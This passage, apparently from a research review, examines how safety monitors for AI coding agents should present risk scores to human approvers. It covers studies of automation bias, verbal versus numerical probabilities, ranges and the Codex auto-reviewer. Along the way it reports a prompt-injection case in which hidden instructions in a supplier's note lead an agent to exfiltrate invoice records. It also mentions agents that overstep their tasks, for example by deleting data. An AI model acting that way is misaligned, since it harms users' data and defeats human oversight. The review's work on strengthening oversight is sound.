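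During the middle stage, people's confidence moved towards the AI's even if they only watched it decide, but their accuracy didn't change. Most participants were already overconfident, and the AI was more confident still, so this shift made their calibration worse. In the first stage, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident. That relationship disappeared once the AI was involved and didn't return in the final stage.

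When the AI gave advice, participants with worse calibrated self-confidence rejected more of its correct answers. The researchers' explanation is that the AI's high confidence had made people surer of themselves, so they kept more of their own answers. A developer working with a monitor that always shows high confidence might likewise become more confident in approving commands without getting better at judging them. But every participant saw the AI's confidence, so the increase in self-confidence could have come partly from working with an accurate AI rather than from the number it displayed.

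Confidence scores can have little visible effect when people have other evidence. An experienced player studied recordings of the trivia matches and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that teams relied on agreement with an AI in 54.8% of revisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, and a confidence score in just 2.2%. The revisions based on a score were right only 52.3% of the time. Ignoring the scores was reasonable, because each team worked with two AIs from different developers whose scores had no common scale. In one example, an AI gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence, while another gave the right one with 87%. The 2.2% could be too low, because people may be influenced by a score without mentioning it.

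Low confidence scores may affect overseers more than high ones. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with an AI. They trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer when it showed a probability below 90% than when it showed none. Higher probabilities had no significant effect on trust or agreement, although the paper's abstract states that they substantially increased trust. The study is small, and all participants saw the displays in the same order. The images that made the AI unsure were probably also harder for the clinicians, which could explain the extra time.

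### Evidence on the approval screen

A monitor could show the developer that one of the matching branches changed an hour ago, instead of a score of 87. The developer can confirm this and judge whether it matters. Warren and colleagues tested how people use evidence when it is one click away. They gave 208 people claims to fact-check, along with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and the documents it had used. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They named the documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right or how certain it was. When the AI also gave a written explanation, they consulted the documents less.

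In an early trial of that experiment, which had no time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and changed the question so that participants would pay attention to the AI. An overseer with a queue of requests is more likely to behave like the people under time pressure. Every version of the display included the percentage, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when evidence replaces it.

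Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) also tested evidence shown on approval screens for agents. Their paper, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describes requests that look harmless on their own but are harmful because of earlier steps. In their example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the type of action are both permitted, so the request alone gives no sign of a problem.

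The researchers assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four screens, 20 to each. Each person made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the decisions were on requests that broke the user's instructions. The conventional screen gave a short description of the action. Another added the action's exact details. A third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows".

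| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Brier score of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

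People given better evidence also took longer and refused more legitimate requests. Suppose the rates in the table held in a workplace where 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. Replacing the conventional screen with the ledger would stop about 3 more harmful actions and cause about 58 more needless blocks. Ignoring the extra time, the change would be worthwhile if a harmful action is at least 19 times as bad as a needless block. It would be worthwhile for protecting customer data but not for protecting branches that are easy to restore.

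The Brier scores measure how well reviewers' confidence matched whether they were right, and lower is better. Hossain and colleagues describe confidence as better calibrated with the ledger than with the log, but a Brier score also falls when people make fewer mistakes. If all reviewers had stated their group's overall accuracy as their confidence, the score would have been about 0.217 with the log and 0.155 with the ledger. Most of the improvement therefore came from better decisions, and the reviewers were not clearly better at recognising which of their decisions were wrong.

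None of the four screens showed a monitor's score. The researchers kept any verdict off the ledger so that reviewers would have to compare the action with the instructions themselves. They also built the ledger's statements from a record the agent could not edit. Both choices matter for a monitor that shows evidence, because a well-written account of the wrong facts can mislead an overseer. Evidence also can't help with problems the software never finds. In a separate test, the system behind the ledger detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the rest would have reached a reviewer without a warning.

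### A judgement before the score

Software can also ask overseers for their own judgement before it reveals the score. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think about a case before they see the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the technique reduced over-reliance.

People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still adopt its mistakes. In the city-photograph experiment, everyone answered first, but people still often switched to the overconfident AI's wrong answers. The trivia teams also guessed first and kept 98% of their correct answers, but they were experts who could discuss each question. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell how much answering first helped.

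An overseer's first judgement would also give the company a record of when people change their minds and in which direction. It would show how suspicious the overseer was at first, which the company needs to know to calibrate scores separately for each level of suspicion. But asking for it would add a step to every command, and a developer who nearly always approves may soon enter the first judgement without thinking. A company could limit the step to commands that could have serious consequences.

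Another approach is to hide a score only when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians making treatment decisions. They were right 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy recovered only to 55%, and clinicians became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. This happened only among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice.

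The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as reassurance. A developer used to seeing high scores on dangerous commands could make the same mistake when a command has no score. The screen would have to display a message that the monitor could not score the command, and even that might not be enough. Hiding scores from everyone avoids this ambiguity but also loses any useful information they contain.

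### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people approving agent actions to see or not see a safety monitor's score. The closest studies varied something else. Hossain and colleagues changed the evidence on the screen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares users approving every action, a model reviewing actions automatically, and standing rules that users write in advance. The model allowed 8 actions and sent 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task, but it gave users no score to rely on.

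A direct test would give two groups the same commands and evidence but show the monitor's score to only one of them. Some harmful commands would need low scores and some harmless ones high scores, because over-reliance can't appear when the monitor is always right. The software would also need to record whether people opened the evidence. Otherwise, if accuracy fell, researchers couldn't tell whether people had stopped looking at the evidence or had looked and then deferred to the score.

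The test would have to be much larger than the approval-screen study, which had 120 decisions on harmful requests per screen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, researchers would need about 450 such decisions in each group, even if decisions by the same person were independent, which they aren't. With six harmful requests per person, each group would need at least 75 people. If only one request in 100 were harmful, which might be more realistic, each person would have to judge 600 requests.

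## Words or numbers

A monitor could warn the developer about the branch-deleting command with "high risk", "87%" or "high (80–90%)". A good format would convey the same degree of danger to every reader and help them make better decisions. It would also help the monitor keep the trust it deserves after it makes a mistake, and let a busy developer take in the warning at a glance. A format can do well on one of these four criteria and badly on another, and most experiments have measured only one.

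Much of the evidence comes from intelligence analysis, where people have long argued about whether analysts should write "likely" or "70%". None of the experiments involved a monitor or an AI agent.

### Shared meaning

Many intelligence agencies use a fixed list of words, each with a probability range. In the US standard, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "likely" 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. The list helps only readers who know it or look it up.

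Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways of showing these ranges to 924 members of the public. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer had in mind. One group saw the range in brackets after the word. Another could see it by hovering over the word, a third could click a link to the full list, and the fourth had no guide.

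| Where readers could find the range | Overlap with the official range | Overlap, revised measure | Best estimate within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% | 82% |
| By hovering over the word | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Behind a link | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Nowhere | 32% | 51% | 59% |

*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) introduced the revised measure. The original measure penalised people for being precise. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, although that range lies entirely within the official one. The revised measure raised every group's result, but results were still much better with brackets.

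Fewer than half of the people with the link or the hover feature used it even once. If a company shows "high risk" on the approval screen and defines it in the documentation, many developers will probably never see the definition.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, also tested numbers without words. They introduced 1,202 people in Canada and the United States to NATO's list, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Each person then read one forecast about 1,000 civilians in danger, with the probability given as a word, a range or both, and estimated the probability the analyst meant. Among people who had seen the full list, their best estimate was within NATO's range for 40% of those who read only the word, 69% of those who read only the range and 69% of those who read both. Adding the word to the range did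 not significantly improve any of three measures of agreement.

People who read only a word barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely". The median estimate for each was about 50%, partly because 37% of these people answered within a percentage point of 50%. Only 6% of those who read a range did so. The forecast may have encouraged that answer, because it was about whether half of the civilians would survive or die.

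The test also favoured numbers, because people had to answer with a percentage. Those who had read a range could copy a figure from it, while those who had read a word had to convert it to a number. Even so, 31% of people with a range on the screen gave a best estimate outside it.

These experiments measured whether readers understood what the sender meant, not whether the sender was right. If a monitor displays "high (80–90%)" for commands that are harmful 7.4% of the time, the range will help developers agree on a figure that is wrong. Mandel and Irwin warn that readers can also mistake such a range, which defines the word "high", for the uncertainty about the particular case.

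A word can also distort how people read the number beside it. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues about the side effects of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risks when they saw only a figure such as "up to 1 in 10", but they overestimated them much more when a word such as "common" accompanied it. If a recalibrated monitor displayed "high (30%)", the word might likewise make 30% seem larger. The experiments by Wintle and by Mandel and Irwin always put the word first, so they don't show whether "30% (high)" would reduce this effect.

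Organisations can also base their definitions on evidence of what people take the words to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and people understood the resulting definitions better than the official ones of the UN's climate panel and of US and British intelligence. A company could ask its developers what they understand by "medium risk" before it defines the level.

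### When harm is "unlikely"

Most commands are harmless, so a monitor that uses words will often need to describe low probabilities. "Unlikely" is a poor word for this because, of the four terms Wintle and colleagues tested, it produced the least agreement with the official range. Estimates also varied more from person to person for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely".

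On average, Wintle and colleagues' participants took "unlikely" to mean 29% in the intelligence reports and 22% on its own, both below the official range's midpoint of 32.5%. They also took "likely" to be more extreme than its official meaning, even when the range followed in brackets. Wintle and colleagues suggest that negative words draw attention to an event not happening, and positive words to reasons it might.

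Other readers took "unlikely" to mean something much closer to an even chance. The median in Mandel and Irwin's experiment was about 50%, and the average in an experiment about share prices was 48%. A developer who sees "harm unlikely" might therefore think of 20% or 50%, and the designer can't predict which.

Even a developer who knows the official meaning of "unlikely" could find it too reassuring. A 20% chance of destroying a colleague's work is large. If harm is more than 4 times as bad as a needless block, the cutoff for blocking is below 20%, so the developer should block every command whose harm is "unlikely" in the US sense. If harm is more than 19 times as bad, the developer should also block the "very unlikely" cases. Monitoring for rare but serious harm requires finer distinctions at the bottom of the scale than these lists provide.

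### Willingness to back a risky action

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports the experiment closest to an approval decision. It tested a common objection to numbers, that "65%" makes a guess look like a measurement. If the objection is right, people who see numbers might be more willing to back a risky action, give analysts' judgement too much weight, or see less need for further information.

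The participants were 407 national security officials on two advanced military education programmes, most of them senior officers, and 3,017 online respondents. Some took part in a separate experiment on estimating probabilities. In the decision experiment, participants read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local security forces. They used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and for waiting for more information.

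One version expressed every probability in words and the other in percentages. In the middle version of the rescue, for example, the hostages were "likely" (a 65% chance) to be in a certain compound. If they were there, special forces were "very likely" (an 80% chance) to bring them out alive. Other versions of the rescue made the prospects better or worse.

| Participants | Proposals | Change in support with numbers |
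|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All | −0.10 (p = 0.49) |
| The same officials | Middle version of the rescue | −0.92 (p = 0.03) |
| 199 other officials | Middle version of the rescue | −0.81 (p < 0.001) |
| Online respondents | All | −0.45 (p < 0.001) |

Seeing numbers instead of words didn't increase people's support for even the most promising proposals, as it should have if they were giving the analysts' judgement more weight. People who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for information. Among the 199 officials, support for waiting averaged 4.1 with numbers and 3.1 with words.

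The evidence that numbers make people more cautious is less consistent. It is strong for the online respondents, but for officials it comes from the middle version of the hostage rescue, the only one of nine cases with a statistically significant effect in the main group. Across all proposals, the main group's support was almost the same whether the proposals used words or numbers.

Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers reduced support. Confusion is an unlikely reason, because people who saw numbers were slightly more confident in their decisions, though not significantly. One possibility is that numbers make it easier to combine the risks. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there, and an 80% chance of saving them if they are, the chance of success is 52%. People can't multiply "likely" by "very likely", and the two together sound more promising than 52%.

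Readers may also have understood the two versions as describing different risks. The numerical version gave a 35% chance of killing or wounding civilians, where the verbal version used "unlikely". Wintle and colleagues' participants took "unlikely" on its own to mean 22% and "likely" to mean 75%. If the officials read the words the same way, the numbers made the rescue look more dangerous and less likely to succeed. The extra caution would then come from the particular percentages chosen to replace the words, rather than from the use of numbers in general.

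A monitor's number could therefore have the opposite effect. A developer who would block at "high risk" might approve at "12%", if they take "high risk" to mean more than 12%. The officials also read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. A score of 87 on an approval screen has no such warning, so the experiment is weaker evidence that developers won't mistake a bare score for a measurement.

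The decisions were hypothetical and had no correct answer. Participants also lost nothing by waiting, whereas a developer who checks a command has to stop other work. More caution would improve decisions if overseers approve too many harmful commands, as many did in the approval-screen study. But where the chance of harm is below the cutoff, more caution would only lead them to block commands needlessly.

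### Asking the overseer for a number

A company that asks developers how suspicious they are before showing them the score must also decide whether they should answer in words or numbers. In their estimation experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked 208 officials and about 1,500 online respondents how likely it was that statements about world affairs were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered with a percentage, and others chose from seven terms ranging from "remote" to "almost certain". Together they made 61,901 estimates.

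To compare the two formats fairly, the researchers converted both into the same seven values for each question. The people who had answered with percentages were less accurate, with average Brier scores 14% worse among officials and 11% worse among online respondents. With other ways of converting the words, the difference was as small as 6% and 4%.

The reason was overconfidence. Officials' estimates were on average 26 points from 50% when they used percentages and 19 points from it when they used words. Most of the difference came from the weakest forecasters, and the difference was not significant among people with above-average accuracy.

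The list may have helped by accident. "Remote" covered everything from 0% to 14%, but people may have avoided it because it sounds closer to zero than that, and so chosen milder words without being any less sure. Either way, a company has little reason to ask developers to rate their suspicion from 0 to 100. A few levels would do, and they would also be enough to calibrate the monitor's scores separately for each level.

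### Credibility after an error

An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, but people may still blame a forecaster who called it "unlikely". Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that forecasters lost less credibility after such an event if they had given a number instead of a word. Their studies covered only forecasts that seemed wrong in hindsight. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) also tested forecasts that turned out right.

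Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser gave the chance of a large rise in words ("unlikely" or "likely") or in numbers (about 20% or 70%). Participants read that they had followed the forecast, investing only if a rise was likely, and then learned how the shares had performed. They rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. The first experiment had 258 participants, and the second had 601 and used 25% and 75% instead.

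| Forecast and result | More credible format |
|---|---|
| Low chance of a rise, but the shares rose | Numbers |
| Low chance of a rise, and the shares fell | Words |
| High chance of a rise, whatever happened | No significant difference |

In both experiments, numbers had a large advantage when a low forecast seemed wrong: 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. Words had the advantage when a low forecast seemed right, by 0.80 standard deviations in the first and 0.46 in the second.

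Collins and Mandel attribute this to the advice each format implies. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets the credit or the blame for what follows. "A 20% chance of rising" is more ambiguous, since it draws attention to the possible rise. At high probabilities, words and numbers imply the same advice. Participants in the second experiment also rated words as clearer about the recommendation than about the probability. The reverse was true for numbers.

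If the same holds for monitors, a developer who approves a command and loses a branch would blame the monitor more if it had shown "harm unlikely" than if it had shown "20%". The format would matter less for false alarms, because those follow high scores. Replacing "high risk" with "87%" would therefore be unlikely to restore developers' trust in a monitor's alarms once they have lost it. The comparison is loose, though, because the forecasts were of a rise in shares, which is good news, and each participant judged only one.

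Preserving a monitor's credibility is useful only if the monitor deserves it. In the second experiment, people's credibility ratings depended mainly on whether the implied advice had led to a good outcome. Once the researchers took that into account, the forecast's numerical error had almost no relation to credibility. Developers who judge a monitor this way could lose trust in well-calibrated scores after one unlucky approval, or keep trusting bad ones after a run of good luck.

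### The case for labels

Using labels avoids stating a probability that nobody has measured. A 2007 US intelligence estimate explained that it used words because exact figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". Exact scores from most monitors also imply too much rigor. If a company has never compared its monitor's scores with outcomes, showing "high risk" is more honest than showing "87%".

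A label can also include advice, which is often what a busy developer needs. It can reflect both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so the developer doesn't have to weigh the two, as they would with a probability. But the monitor may lack relevant information, such as whether a deleted file has a backup, and the developer can't tell from the label what assumptions it is based on.

Labels also make it easier to learn from scarce data. With 100 known harmful commands, a company can estimate how often each of four labels is right much more precisely than it can for each of 101 scores.

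Ease is a weaker reason to use words in a monitor than in reports written by people. People find words easier to produce than numbers, and Mandel and Irwin accept words where ease matters more than clarity. But a monitor's estimates are produced by software, so its designers don't need to make that task easier, and readers generally prefer to receive numbers. Long lists of words aren't easy to read either, and Friedman and colleagues point out that one US agency's list contains 34 terms.

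Words also didn't remove the need for numerical skill. People who were better with numbers interpreted the words more in line with their official meanings, both in Wintle's experiment and in Mandel and Irwin's. Resistance to numbers can fade with use. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures such as "1/10" beside its probability words between 2004 and 2011. Its analysts objected at first, partly because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but got used to them. According to the official who ran the trial, the figures drew more attention to the analysts' judgements.

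A misleading number and a vague word cause different mistakes. If a monitor shows an 87% chance that a command is harmful when the true chance is 7.4%, developers who believe it will all overestimate the risk, and those who block anything above 10% will block the command needlessly. The company can discover the error by comparing scores with outcomes, and then correct the scores. If the monitor shows "high risk", one developer may think of 20% and another of 80%, so they may make different decisions about the same command. The company could use outcomes to measure how often "high risk" commands are harmful, but not to learn what each developer took the label to mean.

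A vague word may do less damage than a badly wrong number, because some developers will happen to read the word correctly. But if the number is roughly right, replacing it with a word loses useful information. A company therefore has good reason to use words until it has checked its scores, and less reason afterwards.

Collins and Mandel recommend separating forecasts from advice, giving forecasts as numbers and supporting advice with well-reasoned arguments. An approval screen could show the advice "Check before approving, because the pattern also matches a branch in use", and add that 30% of past commands with similar scores were harmful. Without records of past outcomes, it could still show the advice and the reason.

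### Codex's change of format

OpenAI's Codex has used both a score and levels for the automatic reviewer that became Auto-review. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, a change preserved in a mirror of Codex's public code, introduced the reviewer's first version in March 2026. The software approved a request automatically only if its risk score was below 80, and did not approve it if the review timed out or returned an unreadable answer. A follow-up change two days later, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, shows that the reviewer gave a broad risk label along with the score.

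The limit of 80 makes little sense as a probability of harm, because an 80% cutoff would be right only if approving a harmful action were a quarter as bad as blocking a harmless one. The score is easier to understand as a general rating of risk, with 80 as the point OpenAI had chosen for refusal. A user who read a 75 beside an approved command as a 75% chance of harm would have been alarmed for no reason.

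The early reviewer's rating also mixed an action's danger with the user's consent. At one stage, its instructions were to mark an action as low or medium risk if the user had explicitly asked for that exact action. A low rating could mean that a command was harmless, or that it was destructive but the user had asked for it. The developer needs to know which is true of the branch-deleting command.

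Later descriptions, such as OpenAI's *running codex safely*, separate the user's authorisation from the risk. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* gives an example record for a command that would have given administrator rights to the agent's account. The record lists the risk as high and the user's authorisation as low, and gives a one-sentence reason for the reviewer's decision to deny the command. Someone reading it can see which judgement to question. For example, if they asked for the change, the authorisation level is wrong, however dangerous the command is.

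OpenAI's current documentation doesn't mention a score, and neither OpenAI's documentation nor Trębacz and colleagues explain the change. Trębacz and colleagues report that the released reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task, such as by deleting data irreversibly. They give no such figure for the version with the limit of 80, so the results don't show whether levels led to better decisions. In both versions, the software acted on the reviewer's output without waiting for a person, so comparing them wouldn't show which format a human overseer would use better.

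## What an exact figure suggests

A company that shows a number beside the branch-deleting command can print "87", "about 90" or "80 to 95". All three indicate roughly the same danger, but an exact figure can make the estimate look better founded than it is. A range can show how rough the estimate is, but the overseer still has to approve or block the command.

### Overprecision

Overprecision is being more certain that an estimate is exact than the evidence justifies. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, distinguish it from two other errors that researchers had also called overconfidence: overestimating one's performance and wrongly ranking oneself above others.

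Suppose an overseer reviews 20 commands and judges 12 correctly, while most colleagues judge 14 correctly. If the overseer believes they got 15 right, they have overestimated their score. If they believe they beat most colleagues, they have ranked themselves too high. If they are certain they got exactly 11 right, they are overprecise, even though 11 is below their actual score.

These errors don't always occur together. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their performance but wrongly believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they do the reverse. Overprecision appears to be more persistent than the other two.

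A monitor score can mislead because of the monitor, the display or the reader. A monitor is overconfident if its probabilities are too close to 0 or 100, or if the ranges it gives are too narrow. A display is too exact if it shows 87 when the data can't distinguish 80 from 95. A reader may see 87 instead of 90 and assume that somebody has measured the risk closely. Recalibration can correct the monitor and rounding can correct the display, but a reader may still misjudge how much evidence supports the score.

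Exactness is also different from certainty about the outcome. A score of "50.0%" is exact, but it expresses complete doubt about whether the command is harmful. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin that someone has flipped and covered. A probability of one half expresses the uncertainty about whether the coin shows heads. There is also a little uncertainty about the one half, because real coins aren't perfectly balanced. And if the person who supplied the coin is a trickster, it may have two heads, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

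The developer doesn't know whether this command is harmful, just as they wouldn't know which side of the covered coin is up. A range such as "80 to 95" expresses uncertainty about the probability of harm. The trickster stands for the possibility that the company estimated that probability from commands unlike this one, for example because it has since changed the agent.

### Ranges from language models

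A company could ask the monitor for a range, but language models tend to give ranges that are much too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious. Each model gave an estimate and a range that should have had a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

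Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates but didn't make them significantly more likely to contain the true value. The newest of these models are from late 2025. Many of the questions resemble what an overseer would want to know about a command, which is how often commands like it are harmful.

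Models also distinguish poorly between levels of certainty. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small, older models to estimate quantities to the nearest power of ten, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini gave ranges that contained the answer 63% of the time when asked for 90% certainty, and 64% of the time when asked for 99%. The researchers suggest that a model behaves as if it considers only part of the range of possible answers and ignores the extremes.

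Some tests can also detect overconfidence when the outcomes are unknown. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports models' confidence in each of the four possible answers to multiple-choice questions. Only one answer could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. Their average total ranged from 135% to 315%, depending on the method and on whether the answer appeared to come from the user or the model. A company could run a similar test by asking its monitor separately for the chance that a command is harmful and the chance that it is harmless. If the answers are 80% and 60%, at least one is too high.

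Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the width of new ranges. On questions with known answers, they divided each error by the width of the model's range and found the value that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed. They then multiplied the model's original width by that value to set how far the new range extends on each side of the estimate. For example, if the value is 2 and a model estimates 30% with a range from 28% to 32%, the width is 4 points, so the new range extends 8 points each way, from 22% to 38%.

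This method is less useful for a monitor's estimates of harm. To apply it, a company would already need to know what share of commands were harmful in each of many groups. It could then calculate a range for those groups directly from the outcomes and wouldn't need the model's range.

### Exactness as a signal

When people adjust a given figure to reach their own estimate, they tend to stay closer to it if it is exact than if it is round. Janiszewski and Uy (2008) found this in five studies in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*. They explain that an exact figure makes people think in smaller units. Someone who starts from 87 may move down a few single points, while someone who starts from 90 may move down in tens.

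Exact figures can also make the person who gives them seem more confident. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested this in 2014. In one experiment, volunteers judged other people's answers to geography questions, and those who gave more exact answers seemed more confident to them (Association for Psychological Science, *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*). In a second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of goods after seeing suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from an audience. When they chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had given more exact figures (InvestmentNews, *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*).

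*How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (2020) reports a preregistered experiment in which 195 participants generally followed advice more as it became more exact, although the relationship wasn't strong. Some researchers had expected extremely exact advice to backfire, but the experiment found no such effect. Participants who thought the advice was better also followed it more, which fits the idea that people read exactness as a sign of quality.

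When a person gives an exact figure, it can be reasonable to infer that they know the quantity well. Someone who doesn't know a distance well, for example, will usually round it. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more exact estimates tended to be more accurate, and that exactness gave information about accuracy beyond what people's stated confidence gave. By contrast, a monitor may output 87 only because it was instructed to avoid round numbers.

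People may already make some allowance for this. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told 112 people that a DVD drive retailed for either $30 or $29.75 and asked them to estimate what the retailer had paid for it. Some read that this was the price at a major retailer, and others watched a computer program appear to calculate it as an average from several shops.

| Where the price came from | Average estimate after seeing $30 | Average estimate after seeing $29.75 |
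|---|---|---|
| A retailer | $8.20 below the price | $4.70 below the price |
| A computer program | $7.60 below the price | $8.10 below the price |

The exact price had a large effect when it came from the retailer (0.82 standard deviations) and almost none when it came from the program. Zhang and Schwarz argue that people assume a human speaker has a reason for being exact, but don't assume this of an automatic calculation. If so, a developer might not read much into the exactness of a score like 87.

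The study is weak evidence that exactness doesn't matter with monitors. Each group had only about 28 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect in the computer condition. The program also did nothing but average prices, whereas a modern monitor can explain its verdict in fluent sentences, which may make its figures seem more like a person's.

*Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of different ways an AI tool could show estimates to gig drivers, also failed to find the expected advantage. The researchers predicted that more detailed estimates would increase trust and that ranges would reduce it, but they found no significant differences in trust between the displays. Drivers did rely on the tool more when they thought its estimates were accurate, even after the researchers controlled for trust.

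### Do ranges reduce trust?

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who didn't rate advisers lower for giving ranges or numerical probabilities. They did give lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure". So a company may be wrong to avoid ranges for fear that people will distrust an uncertain adviser. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most participants who had to pick between two advisers were inclined to choose the one whose advice included uncertainty. The exception was the word "probably", which people disliked in advice from someone who otherwise seemed confident.

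Ranges can even make advice more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, ran 12 further studies with 17,615 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted sports results, such as the total points in a game, and then saw a statistical model's best guess. Half the participants also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and in most studies they chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's.

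Adding a range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice. The effect was in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies and was statistically significant in seven. It was strongest among those whose prediction fell outside the range, perhaps because the range showed them how far their prediction was from the advice.

The range also increased the influence of bad advice. In one study, the adviser's predictions were random numbers and less accurate than participants' own, but participants still chose the adviser's prediction 35.4% of the time with a range and 31.1% without one. If the true chance of harm is 7.4%, changing "87%" to "87% (80–95%)" could therefore make a wrong score more convincing, especially to a developer whose own estimate is well below 80%.

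These studies measured whether people followed advice. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) measured trust directly in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read short texts containing figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some texts gave only the figure, some added a range, and some added a sentence saying that the true figure could be higher or lower. The table combines the results of the first four experiments and shows effects in standard deviations, compared with the figure alone.

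| What the text added | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence about uncertainty | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

People who saw a range noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the number only a little less and its source almost as much. The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website and had 1,531 participants. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no significant effect on trust.

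In one experiment, showing a range beside the best estimate had no significant effect on trust in the number, but showing only the range reduced trust by more than a third of a standard deviation. "80 to 95" may therefore seem less trustworthy than "87 (80 to 95)", even though both describe the same uncertainty.

Some loss of trust would be appropriate for a monitor whose scores haven't been checked. A warning such as "this score may be inaccurate" would probably reduce trust more than a range would, and a company could use it honestly even if it had no outcomes from which to calculate a range. As with the warnings in the city-photograph experiment, though, it might also lead developers to dismiss correct alarms.

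The type of uncertainty may affect how people react. Rude (2023) proposed that experts seem more credible when they give a single figure on matters they could know and a range on matters of chance. Sports results depend partly on chance, but the monitor could check whether a colleague still uses a branch. A developer might therefore take a range as a sign that the monitor hadn't checked.

A range for an unemployment rate or a game's score also differs from a range for a probability, because the true rate or score is a number that can fall inside the range. The branch-deleting command will turn out to be either harmful or harmless, so checking whether "80 to 95" was right requires the outcomes of many similar commands.

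### Three harmful cases in forty

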